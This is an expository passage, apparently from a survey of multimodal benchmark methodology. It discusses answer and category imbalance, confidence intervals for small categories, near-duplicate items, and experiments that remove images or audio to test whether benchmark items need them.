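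Rare answers may simply be harder. To check, Kafle and Kanan trained MCB only on questions whose answers occurred fewer than 1,000 times. For every question type, it did better on these questions than MCB trained on the whole dataset. MCB could therefore learn the rare answers, but training on everything had biased it towards the common ones. Part of the improvement probably came from having fewer answers to choose from in the smaller training set. The result is still evidence that a model relied on the skew, which counting the contents of the test set could not show.

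A simpler option is to report accuracy on frequent and rare answers separately, as *Look, Listen, and Answer* (2024) does for a dataset derived from MUSIC-AVQA.

### Question types and the mean over types

Question types are just as uneven as answers. In Agrawal and colleagues' dataset, 10.28% of the questions begin with "How many" and 8.98% with "What color", but only 2.90% with "Where" and 1.20% with "Why". This imbalance gives developers who want a higher score little reason to work on the rarer questions. Kafle and Kanan report that a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "Is" or "Are" raises overall accuracy by more than 5%, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly adds only 4.1%.

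Kafle and Kanan recommend reporting accuracy for each of their 12 question types and the mean of the 12. They also calculate the harmonic mean, which is 12 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the accuracies. One very low accuracy lowers it sharply. The plain network that beat MCB on overall accuracy has a harmonic mean of 42.80%, against 58.03% for MCB, partly because it scored 13.45% on questions about what objects can be used for.

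Small question types can decide a ranking based on this mean. In the same comparison, a system called RAU beat the contest winner by 84.26% to 81.86% on overall accuracy but trailed it by 67.81% to 67.90% on the mean over types. The published percentages imply that only 171 of the roughly half a million test questions were about the uses of objects, and that the contest winner got 60 of them right and RAU 54. That difference of six questions is worth 0.29 points in the mean, about three times the contest winner's lead, so it was enough to reverse the order.

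### Speech, sound, music and video

Audio benchmarks differ greatly in what their recordings contain. The 1,000-item subset of MMAU that researchers usually run has about equal numbers of items on speech, music and other sounds. *MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds recordings that mix these types. *MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) adds further categories, such as locating sounds in space and comparing several recordings.

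| Content | MMAU subset | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 333 (33.3%) | 294 (29.4%) | 891 (16.8%) |
| Other sounds | 333 (33.3%) | 165 (16.5%) | 1,654 (31.2%) |
| Music | 334 (33.4%) | 206 (20.6%) | 1,618 (30.5%) |
| Mixed | 0 | 335 (33.5%) | 191 (3.6%) |
| Special categories | 0 | 0 | 1,132 (21.3%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,305 |

The MMAU counts come from Foo and colleagues, and the MMAR counts are the ones that fit its published accuracies. The MMAU-Pro counts are less certain. Its categories add up to 5,486, more than the stated total, so some items probably belong to two categories. Foo and colleagues also count only 1,047 items on other sounds, which would lower the share of such items from 31% to 20%.

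These counts describe the recordings, not what the questions require, so each benchmark's share of mixed audio is an upper limit on how much it tests combining different kinds of sound within a recording.

MUSIC-AVQA sorts its questions by whether they ask about the sound, the picture or the relation between them. Of the 8,113 questions that Liu and colleagues list as additions, 1,971 (24%) are about the sound, 1,877 (23%) about the picture and 4,265 (53%) about both. Adding questions to rebalance the answers can therefore also change the share of questions about each modality, unless the additions match the original proportions.

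Coverage can also be uneven within a modality. Western and Chinese music account for 86% of the music items in MMAU-Pro, while Latin American music has 11 items and Middle Eastern music has seven. Kumar and colleagues report accuracies of 25.0% and 75.0% for different models on Middle Eastern music. Seven items marked right or wrong cannot produce either score, so it seems that fewer than seven counted towards the result.

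The cost of a small category is easy to calculate. With n independent items and an accuracy of p, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

MMAU-Pro has 87 instruction-following items, which test whether a model obeys requirements such as a length limit when responding to a recording. At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points, and narrowing it to ±5 would take about 385 items. GPT-4o Audio scored 82.5% on this category and its smaller version scored 79.7%. Each score has an interval of about ±8 points, so the category can't show which of the two follows instructions better.

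In MMAR, small categories can reverse a ranking. The table compares GPT-4o mini Audio, which takes the recording as input, with a system in which an audio-language model describes the recording and OpenAI's o1, a language model, answers from the description.

| Recording | Items | Description + o1 | GPT-4o mini Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 294 | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| Music | 206 | 43.2% | 35.9% |
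| Other sounds | 165 | 48.5% | 38.8% |
| Sounds and speech | 218 | 56.9% | 60.1% |
| Music and speech | 82 | 45.1% | 57.3% |
| All three | 24 | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Sounds and music | 11 | 18.2% | 45.5% |
| **Plain mean over items** | 1,000 | 53.0% | 50.6% |
| **Mean over categories** | | 45.9% | 49.5% |

The system with o1 leads GPT-4o mini Audio by 2.4 points when every item counts equally but trails it by 3.6 when every category counts equally. The reversal depends on the category with sounds and music, which has 11 items. The o1 system got two of them right, and GPT-4o mini Audio got five. Without that category, the o1 system has the higher mean over categories, 50.5% to 50.2%. Similarly, on MMAU-Pro, Audio Flamingo 2 beats SALMONN-13B by 42.6% to 39.6% on the published weighted average but loses by 35.2% to 38.2% on the mean over the benchmark's 12 categories. Most of that deficit comes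 from a category with seven items.

Merging the small categories gives a more reliable picture. On the 665 MMAR items with only one kind of audio, o1 leads by 53.5% to 46.8%. On the 335 mixed items, GPT-4o mini Audio leads by 58.2% to 51.9%, perhaps because a written description loses more when several things are audible at once. The lead on mixed items could still be partly due to chance. If both differences hold, GPT-4o mini Audio would outscore o1 on any benchmark with more than about 52% mixed recordings, and the MMAU subset, which has none, could not show this advantage. Per-category results are therefore most useful when evaluators report the number of items and merge categories too small to interpret.

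### Near-duplicates and effective size

The formula for the interval assumes that items are independent. If a benchmark contains ten nearly identical questions about nearly identical videos, a model will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong, so they provide little more information than one.

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition in multiple-choice video benchmarks as part of an audit of 115 benchmarks, which they also tested for shortcuts. They used neural networks to turn each video and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content. For each pair of items, they multiplied the similarity of the videos by the similarity of the questions, so the product is close to 1 only if both are alike.

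For n items, these products form an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ of K/n add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of the variety in the sample. The Vendi score, which Song and colleagues call the effective size, is

exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

If 200 items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0 and the effective size is 1. If no two items have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/200 and the effective size is 200. Ten groups of 20 identical items, with nothing in common between groups, have an effective size of 10. Partial similarity also reduces the effective size, so two items with a similarity of 0.5 have an effective size of about 1.75.

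Song and colleagues found that 200-item samples from video benchmarks have a median effective size of 32, and that 39 benchmarks have an effective size of 20 or less. Effective size is more useful for comparing benchmarks measured in the same way than as a literal count of distinct items, because many embeddings give even unrelated texts a fairly high similarity. If all 200 items were different but every pair had a similarity of 0.5, the effective size would be only 28.

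The effective size is also not the n to use for a confidence interval. At 50% accuracy, the interval is about ±7 points with 200 independent items and about ±17 with 32. The wider interval would be right only if a model's errors were as closely related as the embeddings are, and checking that requires running the model.

A direct count supports this, with near-duplicate questions making up at least half of the items in 63 benchmarks. But Song and colleagues lost only 1.1% of items when they removed near-duplicates from their own samples before testing models. The two checks presumably used different criteria, and many of the near-duplicate questions may be the same template applied to different videos. A repeated question such as "How many people are in the room?" can still be a new test of counting each time the room changes, although repeating a template also makes it easier to learn which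 answers are common.

Evaluators can correct for near-duplicates without deleting any by weighting each item by one divided by the number of items in its near-duplicate group. Suppose a model gets four near-identical items right and a fifth, unrelated item wrong. Its plain accuracy is 80%, but its weighted accuracy is 50%, because the four items together count as much as the fifth. This reweighting changed accuracy by more than 1% on 93 of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues examined. The result depends on how similar two items must be to belong to the same group, so evaluators should fix that threshold before they see any scores.

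Designers who are still choosing items can set limits instead. To assemble 10,000 items from existing video benchmarks, Song and colleagues started with a maximum of one item per video, five per question template and 5% of the total from any one source, and they recorded every exception for scarce categories. Such limits can break up matched items. For example, allowing only one item per video would remove one of two questions that share a video.

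Duplicates also occur across benchmarks. A tenth of the items in the audit use videos that appear in another benchmark, and PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI share 191 questions. Models get nearly identical scores on those two, so a good result on both is not much stronger evidence than a good result on one.

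## Taking the image away: experiments on image benchmarks

Evaluators can withhold a benchmark's images and see which questions a model still answers correctly. A correct answer that isn't a lucky guess shows that the model did not need the image for that question, but not that it ignores the image when it has one. For example, a model may be able to answer from its training data that spiders have eight legs, yet still use a photograph of the spider when given one. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model needed the image, because the model may have been able to guess the answer but declined to give one.

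### Four ways to withhold an image

The simplest way to remove the image is to leave it out and keep the prompt unchanged, so that it still refers to a picture. Some models then decline to answer, which usually counts as wrong, while others answer as if the picture were there. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, put 200 questions about nonexistent images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked which celestial object the image showed, one model answered Saturn, one Mars and one the Moon. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Prompt wording therefore affects how often a model declines to answer, and so its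 text-only score.

Evaluators can also replace the image with a blank one or with random noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, had to give plain grey images to two of their 16 models, which did not work properly without a picture. But "no" is a reasonable answer when a model is asked whether a blank image shows a fracture. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced chest radiographs with noise or with a photograph of a cat. Three vision-language models then said "no" to every question they answered about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy on those questions therefore equalled the share whose correct answer was "no", and would have ranged from 0% if every patient had the finding to 100% if none did. But with no picture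 at all, one of the three, Qwen3-VL-32B, said "yes" to 30.5% of the questions.

Replacing the image with one from another item gives the model an ordinary input. Madaan and colleagues prefer this method in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* because models may respond unpredictably to blank images, which they don't normally receive. But the wrong image can mislead the model, so swapping can understate how well it could do from the text alone. For example, if the question asks what colour the apple is and a green apple replaces a red one, a model that would have guessed "red" from the text will now answer "green". The new image may also happen to give the right answer, which is common with yes/no questions.

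Finally, evaluators can leave the image out, tell the model so, and ask for its best guess. This should reduce refusals, but it also changes the task, and at least one model did worse with this instruction than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image.

Refusals lower a model's text-only score to (1 − r)a, where r is the share of items it declines and a is the share of the others it gets right. A model that declines half the items of a four-option test and guesses on the rest scores 12.5%, half the chance level. A text-only score well below chance is therefore usually a sign of refusals or unreadable answers, and is weak evidence about whether the items need their images.

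### MMStar and its measures of gain and leakage

In an influential early audit, Chen and colleagues gave the questions and options from six image benchmarks to 22 language models that cannot process images. Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, where random guessing scores 22.1%. At least six of eight strong language models chose the right answer on 57.2% of the items in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Some questions contained their own answers, such as one that asked for the shape of "the round dirt circle".

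The prompt had a large effect on these scores. Qwen1.5-72B scored 8.8% on SEED, a benchmark of natural images, when it received only the question and options, and 40.7% when the prompt also contained two worked examples. Its average over the six benchmarks rose from 26.9% to 43.6%. Chen and colleagues used the examples to reduce refusals and get answers in the right format, so the lower scores mostly measured whether the model would answer.

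They also proposed two measures. Multi-modal gain is another name for input gain. Multi-modal leakage compares a vision-language model without images to its own text backbone:

leakage = max(0, text-only score of the vision-language model − score of its text backbone).

The language-model backbone has had no training on images. If the full model does better without the image than its backbone does, Chen and colleagues suspect that test items leaked into the multimodal training data. On MMMU, the backbone of Sphinx-X-MoE scored 25.7%, while the full model scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them. The gain from images was therefore only 1.2 points, and the leakage, measured as the full model's lead over its backbone when neither sees the images, was 17.9 points.

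Much of this leakage seems to come from the prompt. To calculate it, Chen and colleagues tested the backbones without worked examples. With two examples, the same backbone scored 35.1% on MMMU, which would reduce the leakage to 8.5 points. On SEED, the leakage would fall from 26.4 points to 4.1. Multimodal training teaches a model to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected form, and the formula counts that improvement as leakage. The rest could come from leaked items or from training on questions with similar patterns.

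Chen and colleagues then built MMStar, which was meant to contain only items that can't be answered without their images. They pooled 22,401 items from the six benchmarks, removed those that three or more of eight language models answered correctly, and had three experts help select 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. On MMStar, the 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, compared with 24.6% for random guessing. These scores are weaker evidence that the items require images than they seem, because the filtering had already removed many of the items that the eight models could answer, including some they had guessed correctly. Refusals also lowered the scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2% overall, with 2.4% on broad questions about the picture and 25.6% on mathematics, which suggests that it mostly declined the broad questions and attempted the mathematics.

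Refusals also make gains hard to compare. A model that sensibly declines to answer when the image is missing gets a lower score without images, and so a larger gain, even if its vision is no better. GPT-4V and InternLM-XComposer2 scored 57.1% and 55.4% on MMStar with images, but their gains were 43.6 and 28.1 points. Almost all of the difference comes from their scores without images, which were 13.5% for GPT-4V and 27.3% for InternLM-XComposer2. If GPT-4V had guessed at random instead of scoring below chance, its gain would have been 32.5 points.

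### Testing whether items gain nothing from the image

Two and a half years later, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev and colleagues) retested MMStar with two small open models, InternVL3-8B and Ristretto-3B, and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano. The models did equally well with and without the image on 20.2% of the items, but many such ties occur by chance. Suppose a single model gets 60% of items right with images and 25% without, and the two results are independent. It will be right both times on 15% of the items and wrong both times on 30%, so 45% of the items will appear to gain nothing from the image.

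Degtiarev and colleagues estimated the number of chance ties with a permutation test:

1. For each item, count how many of the three models are right with the image and how many are right without it. The item is a tie if the two counts are equal.
2. Shuffle the results without images across the items, so that the result with the image for item 1 is now paired with, say, the result without the image for item 842. Use the same shuffle for all three models. Each model keeps its overall accuracy, and models that tended to succeed on the same items still do, but any connection between the two runs on a particular item disappears.
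3. Count the ties again.
4. Repeat this 999 times and compare the real number of ties with the shuffled ones.

The shuffled data had ties on 17.0% of the items on average, and no shuffle reached 20.2%. The p-value is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles can give. The excess is 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 items. The test can't identify those 48 items, because it only compares totals.

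Even the excess does not measure how many items models can answer from the text. Of the 303 ties, all three models got 164 wrong both with and without the image, and all three got only 26 right without it. Some of the 164 may have a wrong reference answer, since on 134 items all the readable answers given with the image agreed on an option other than the reference answer. Still, the excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where knowledge can replace the image, and absent from broad questions about the picture (−1.7).

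Refusals complicate this result too. Without images, 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's answers contained no readable choice, compared with 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. When Degtiarev and colleagues left gpt-5-nano out, the excess rose to 7.7 points. Including a model that rarely answers without the image can make it harder to detect items that other models can answer from the text. The direction of the finding is therefore more reliable than its size, and MMStar seems to contain far fewer text-answerable items than the benchmarks it came from.

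The method worked less well on HallusionBench, a yes/no test whose designers labelled which items need the image. The excess there was 5.4 points, but when Degtiarev and colleagues ranked the items by how much the image helped the three models, the ranking matched the designers' labels no better than chance. Three models are probably too few to classify individual yes/no items.

### Frontier models without images

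Asadi and colleagues tested four of the strongest models of 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. Three of the benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The researchers used the same prompts in both conditions, naming the benchmark, telling the model to use the image and, for the multiple-choice tests, requiring it to choose an option.

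The researchers divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called this ratio the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. This was especially striking for MMMU-Pro, because its designers had tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

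The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. Asadi and colleagues published the figures needed to do so for three models on three of the benchmarks. The last column of the table below shows the ratio after subtracting the chance level from both accuracies. Chance is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
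|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
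| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The average of the nine ratios falls from 63% to 47%, so these models could still reach almost half of their above-chance accuracy without the images. The correction would matter most for VQA-RAD, which has only yes/no questions.

Asadi and colleagues write that in every case, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. Their figures contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them, and on MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the three models with images and the lowest without them. It may have relied more on the images, but it may also have declined to answer more often when they were missing.

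Some of the accuracy without images may come from leaked test items. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt improved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name contains no information about microscopy or medicine, so it presumably helped the model recall either particular items or the kind of answer that tends to be correct on that benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 answered the questions from three benchmarks once with the ordinary prompt and once with a guessing prompt, which added a statement that the image had been removed, an instruction to take its best guess and a request for its reason. It scored lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with the ordinary prompt in 23 subjects and with the guessing prompt in five, and two subjects were tied. If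 the two prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

They conclude that when the model behaves as if it had an image, it works differently and exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. That is possible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the added text changed several things at once. It also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. A model told to guess may also reason less carefully or choose more cautious answers. Designers often use a guessing prompt to find items that don't need their images, and for GPT-5.1 this would have missed some. The comparison covers only one model, so running both prompts is safer than assuming that the ordinary one always gives the higher score.

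Text-only scores also change as models improve. In *MMGist*, Yuan and colleagues gave five models from different developers, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, questions without images and collected eight answers per item from each. The average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. None of the five was its developer's strongest model, yet their average was higher than the best results from the 22 language models Chen and colleagues tested in 2024, which were 61.3% and 42.9%. The newer models may know more, or they may have seen more of the test items in training. Either way, an item that needed its image in 2024 may not need it now, so a text-only score is valid only for the models that produced it.

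Asking a model the same question several times only partly separates knowledge from luck. If a model always picks option B when it doesn't know the answer, it will be right eight times out of eight on about a quarter of those four-option items. Combining several models reduces this problem because they are less likely to share the same habit.

How results are combined also matters. Ahmed and colleagues found that, for 46.1% of the questions in their collection, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This share grows as more models are included, even if they are only guessing. On a test with four options, at least one of five independent random guessers would be right on 76% of the items. The separate results for the ten kinds of image they tested are more informative. The benefit of the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, a variation that a single average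 would have hidden.

Recent benchmarks can still be hard to answer without their images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a text-only run of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 522 visual reasoning tasks at its highest effort setting. A judge scored the written answers. The model passed 67 tasks (13%) at least once in three attempts but only four (0.8%) all three times. With a single attempt per task, some lucky passes would have looked like tasks that can be answered from the text alone. One lucky pass was on a question about which side of a person a puck had gone past, which GPT-6 Astra got wrong all three times when it was shown the scene.

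Other passes came from clues in the wording. One task asked what had probably created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported that answer. Without the image, GPT-6 Astra suggested a flash flood or mudflow and cited uprooted trees and exposed roots. The words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" make a flood likely, and the invented evidence happened to fit the picture. Asking a model for visible evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that it used the image.

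### Swapping images and swapping questions

Madaan and colleagues measured what the image and the question each contribute on 23 benchmarks by swapping them between items. They used three Cambrian-1 models, released in 2024, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and took the majority answer. They ran each benchmark four times, including a normal run in which every image kept its own question. In the text-only run, they replaced the image with one from another item, and in the image-only run, they replaced the question. In the last run, they replaced both to get a baseline for how often the models would be right without useful input.

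With the right question and a wrong image, the models beat this baseline by 34.9 points on AI2D, 26 on GQA, 17.5 on ScienceQA and 11.4 on MMMU. With the right image and a wrong question, they beat it by 41 points on MMBench, a general test of visual abilities. Only four benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V*) seemed to require both the image and the question. Like the cat-and-dog test, POPE and MME include questions about the same images with both "yes" and "no" as correct answers.

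The meaning of the image-only scores depends on the answer options. In the experiments by Madaan and colleagues, the options almost certainly stay with the original item when the question changes, although the paper doesn't say so outright. An advantage of 41 points would be very hard to explain if the right answer were usually missing from the options. The researchers also describe models ignoring the question and choosing options that match the picture. "Image-only" therefore means the image plus the options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish vision-language benchmark, states explicitly that the model still receives the options of multiple-choice items in its run without the question.

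A model can often answer a multiple-choice item from the image and the options, without the question. If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa and the options are "a dog", "a lorry", "a lighthouse" and "a ladder", the first is the best choice whatever the question is. Such an item doesn't test whether the model understood the question, but unlike an item that can be answered without the image, it still requires the model to recognise the dog. This weakness may not matter much in a test of object recognition, but a test of reasoning about a chart should not contain such items.

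Madaan and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove text shortcuts have created image-only ones. Models given only the image scored above the baseline on several benchmarks meant to make the image necessary, including MMStar, MMMU-Pro and MMVP. The pattern is plausible, because a filter that only tests models without images cannot detect items that can be answered from the image alone. However, the study compares different benchmarks, not the same benchmark before and after a repair. Some of these image-only items may already have been in the original pool, in which case removing the text-answerable items would have increased their share of the test without creating new shortcuts.

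The main results also come from models that are now more than two years old. Madaan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, both from 2025. The Qwen models scored about ten points higher than Cambrian-1 on MMBench, but their image-only scores also rose. On POPE, all the models remained near the baseline when either input was wrong, and on GQA and MMMU-Pro the newer models depended on single inputs about as much as the older ones. The general pattern therefore seems to hold across model generations, although the exact margins probably differ. The newer models tested were also small.

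### Chest radiographs

Lotfinia and colleagues combined image removal with image swaps, which are more informative. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes/no questions about chest radiographs. One system, the medical language model MedGemma-27B-text, received only the questions. It scored 55.3%, higher than two vision-language models that received the radiographs, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%).

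The text-only model did this largely by answering "yes", which it did for 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. In one group of 452 questions, the finding was always present. The model scored 91.8% there, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B, the vision-language model with the highest overall score, although always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. In another group of 1,400 questions, 650 had the correct answer "yes" and 750 had "no". The model scored 46.4% on these, less than the 53.6% for always answering "no". The remaining 696 questions asked whether a sentence from a report matched the radiograph. The model declined to answer 251 of these, and Lotfinia and colleagues excluded such refusals when calculating its accuracy. Counting them as wrong would lower its overall score from 55.3% to 49.8%.

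Lotfinia and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, so that always giving the same answer would score only 50%. On the 1,976 questions whose answer depended on the radiograph, the text-only model reached 53.0% and the best vision-language model, Gemma-4-26B, reached 63.4%. The radiographs therefore did help, although they had appeared not to in the group of questions with only "yes" answers.

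The same problem affects comparisons with doctors. On 80 cases that all had the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it answers "yes" to everything. On 200 cases, half of which had the finding, two of the radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and no system scored above 73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues then tested whether the models used the radiographs. They kept each question but replaced the radiograph with another patient's, once with the same correct answer and once with the opposite one. A model that uses the relevant evidence should change its answer more often in the second case. Gemma-4-26B changed 22% of its originally correct answers when the correct answer stayed the same and 54% when it was reversed. For Mistral-Small-4-119B, the figures were 14% and 15%, so replacing the image changed some of its answers, but about equally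 often whether or not the correct answer changed. LLaVA-Med-7B never changed its answer. The patients also differed in other ways, such as the medical devices visible in the radiograph, so a model that passes this test may be responding to something that accompanies the finding rather than to the finding itself.

A text-only run cannot settle whether a model uses its images, because a model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Of the answers about findings that Qwen3-VL-32B originally got right, it still gave 64.3% without the radiograph, and it changed 48.4% when it received a radiograph with the opposite correct answer. These percentages add up to 112.7%, so the model could give at least 12.7% of the answers without any radiograph but changed them when it received a different one.

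## Taking the sound away: experiments on audio benchmarks

Evaluators can run an audio benchmark without its recordings, just as they can run an image benchmark without its images. Two further tests suit sound especially well: playing the model only part of a recording, and replacing speech with a transcript, which keeps the words but not the voice.

### Three benchmarks without their recordings

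Foo and colleagues ran eight audio-language models of up to about 30 billion parameters on MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. Each model answered once with the recordings and once with only the question and options. They also tested each model's text backbone on the questions. Their main measure, the text-prior rate, is the accuracy without audio divided by the accuracy with it. The table gives averages over the eight models. Its last column shows the same ratio after subtracting the chance level from both accuracies.

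| Benchmark | Full audio | No audio | Text backbone | Text-prior rate | Rate above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 72% | 42% |

Guessing accounts for much of the uncorrected rates, and the corrected rate for MMAR is probably lower than the last column suggests. Foo and colleagues assume a chance level of 25% for MMAR, but some of its questions have only two or three options, and Ma and colleagues, who built the benchmark, put chance at 29.3%. With that value, the models kept only 18% of their above-chance accuracy, and their text backbones scored about one point above chance. The problem is more serious for MMAU, where the models averaged almost 20 points above chance without the audio.

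Individual models differ widely from these averages. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni share a text backbone, which scored 45.5% on MMAU. Without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 scored higher than Qwen2.5-Omni on MMAU (60.9% vs. 48.7%) but lower on MMAR (33.1% vs. 41.3%). If audio training had only taught Audio Flamingo 3 more about sound, it should have done well on both benchmarks. It seems more likely that it learned something specific to questions like MMAU's, either from similar training questions or from leaked test items.

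Most models scored higher without audio than their backbones did, and Foo and colleagues conclude that multimodal training strengthens the language prior. Part of the increase may occur because the trained models are more likely to give an answer. The two versions of Qwen3-Omni scored 56.6% and 55.8% on MMAU without audio, while their backbones scored 50.8% and 38.6%. The backbones are variants of the same language model, so differences in knowledge about sound probably don't explain the whole 12-point gap between them.

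How much audio helps also depends on the kind of question. The next table again shows averages over the eight models. "Half clip" is the mean accuracy when a model receives only the first or only the second half of the recording.

| Questions | Items | Full audio | Half clip | No audio | Input gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU-Pro, instruction following | 87 | 52.6% | 36.2% | 15.7% | 36.9 |
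| MMAU, speech | 333 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 27.7 |
| MMAR, speech | 294 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 34.9% | 27.0 |
| MMAU, other sounds | 333 | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% | 25.6 |
| MMAU-Pro, speech | 891 | 57.6% | 49.6% | 33.0% | 24.7 |
| MMAU, music | 334 | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% | 18.8 |
| MMAU-Pro, other sounds | 1,047 | 44.5% | 43.7% | 41.6% | 2.9 |
| MMAU-Pro, open-ended | 625 | 66.0% | 65.6% | 67.9% | −1.9 |

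Models score about 25 to 28 points higher on speech questions when they are given the recording, but only 2.9 points higher on MMAU-Pro's questions about other sounds. They already scored 41.6% on those questions without audio, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model uses the recording.

The first and last rows are harder to interpret. A program scores the instruction-following answers by checking whether they follow format rules. A model that says it can't hear anything will usually fail such a check, so the gain of 36.9 points may mostly reflect refusals. A small language model judges the open-ended answers, which scored slightly higher without audio. Foo and colleagues suggest that the recording can be a distraction. The judge may also accept plausible general answers, which a model can give without the audio.

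### How much of a recording a model needs

Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two, three, four or five equal pieces and ran the models on each piece separately. They defined the retention rate as the average accuracy on the pieces divided by the accuracy on the full recording. For speech in MMAU, accuracy averaged 57.5% on half clips and was 67.2% on full recordings, a retention rate of 86%.

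This rate includes the questions that a model can answer without audio. On MMAU-Pro's questions about other sounds, models retain 98% of their accuracy with half a clip, but they still retain 93% with no audio. A better measure is the share of the input gain that half a clip provides. It is about two-thirds for speech in all three benchmarks, 82% for other sounds in MMAU and 93% for music. The difference makes sense because a few seconds of a song usually reveal its genre, while a speaker may mention the relevant fact only once.

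Foo and colleagues then sorted the items for each model. An item is text-solvable if the model gets it right both with and without the recording, and audio-needed if it gets it right only with the recording. On MMAU, 39.5% of items were text-solvable on average and 29.1% were audio-needed. The models got another 5% right only without the recording and the remaining 26% wrong both times. Some items in every group are there by luck.

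The researchers call an audio-needed item fragment-sufficient if the model answers it correctly from at least one piece of the recording. Depending on the benchmark, 3.0% to 4.2% of audio-needed items were not fragment-sufficient, and the researchers conclude that nearly 96% of audio-needed items require only a fragment.

The design makes this test very easy to pass by guessing. Someone guessing independently among four options would be right at least once in two attempts 44% of the time, and at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. Foo and colleagues don't specify which number of pieces defines the category. If a success on any of the 14 pieces counts (2 + 3 + 4 + 5), the guesser would pass 98% of the time, more often than the models did.

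However, a model's answers to the same question are not independent. The model got all of these items wrong without audio, and it may repeat the same wrong answer for every uninformative piece, so the true rate of lucky passes is probably lower. Running each question with the same number of pieces from an unrelated recording would estimate this rate.

The test also leaves out every item that the model gets wrong with the full recording. If current models are bad at combining information from different parts of a recording, many of the items that require this will be among the 26% that they fail. The result therefore applies only to items that need audio and that these models can solve, so it doesn't show that the benchmarks contain few questions about whole recordings.

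### Silence and answer scoring

Some researchers play the model silence instead of leaving the audio out. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du et al., 2025) replaced every recording with 30 seconds of silence and tested five models. Their average accuracy was 49.8% on MMAU, 36.6% on MMAR and 37.8% on MMSU, a benchmark of spoken language. The MMAR average seems slightly too high, because it includes a score of 46.5% for Kimi-Audio that appears elsewhere in the paper as 40.5%. The lower score fits the results by category and would reduce the average to 35.4%.

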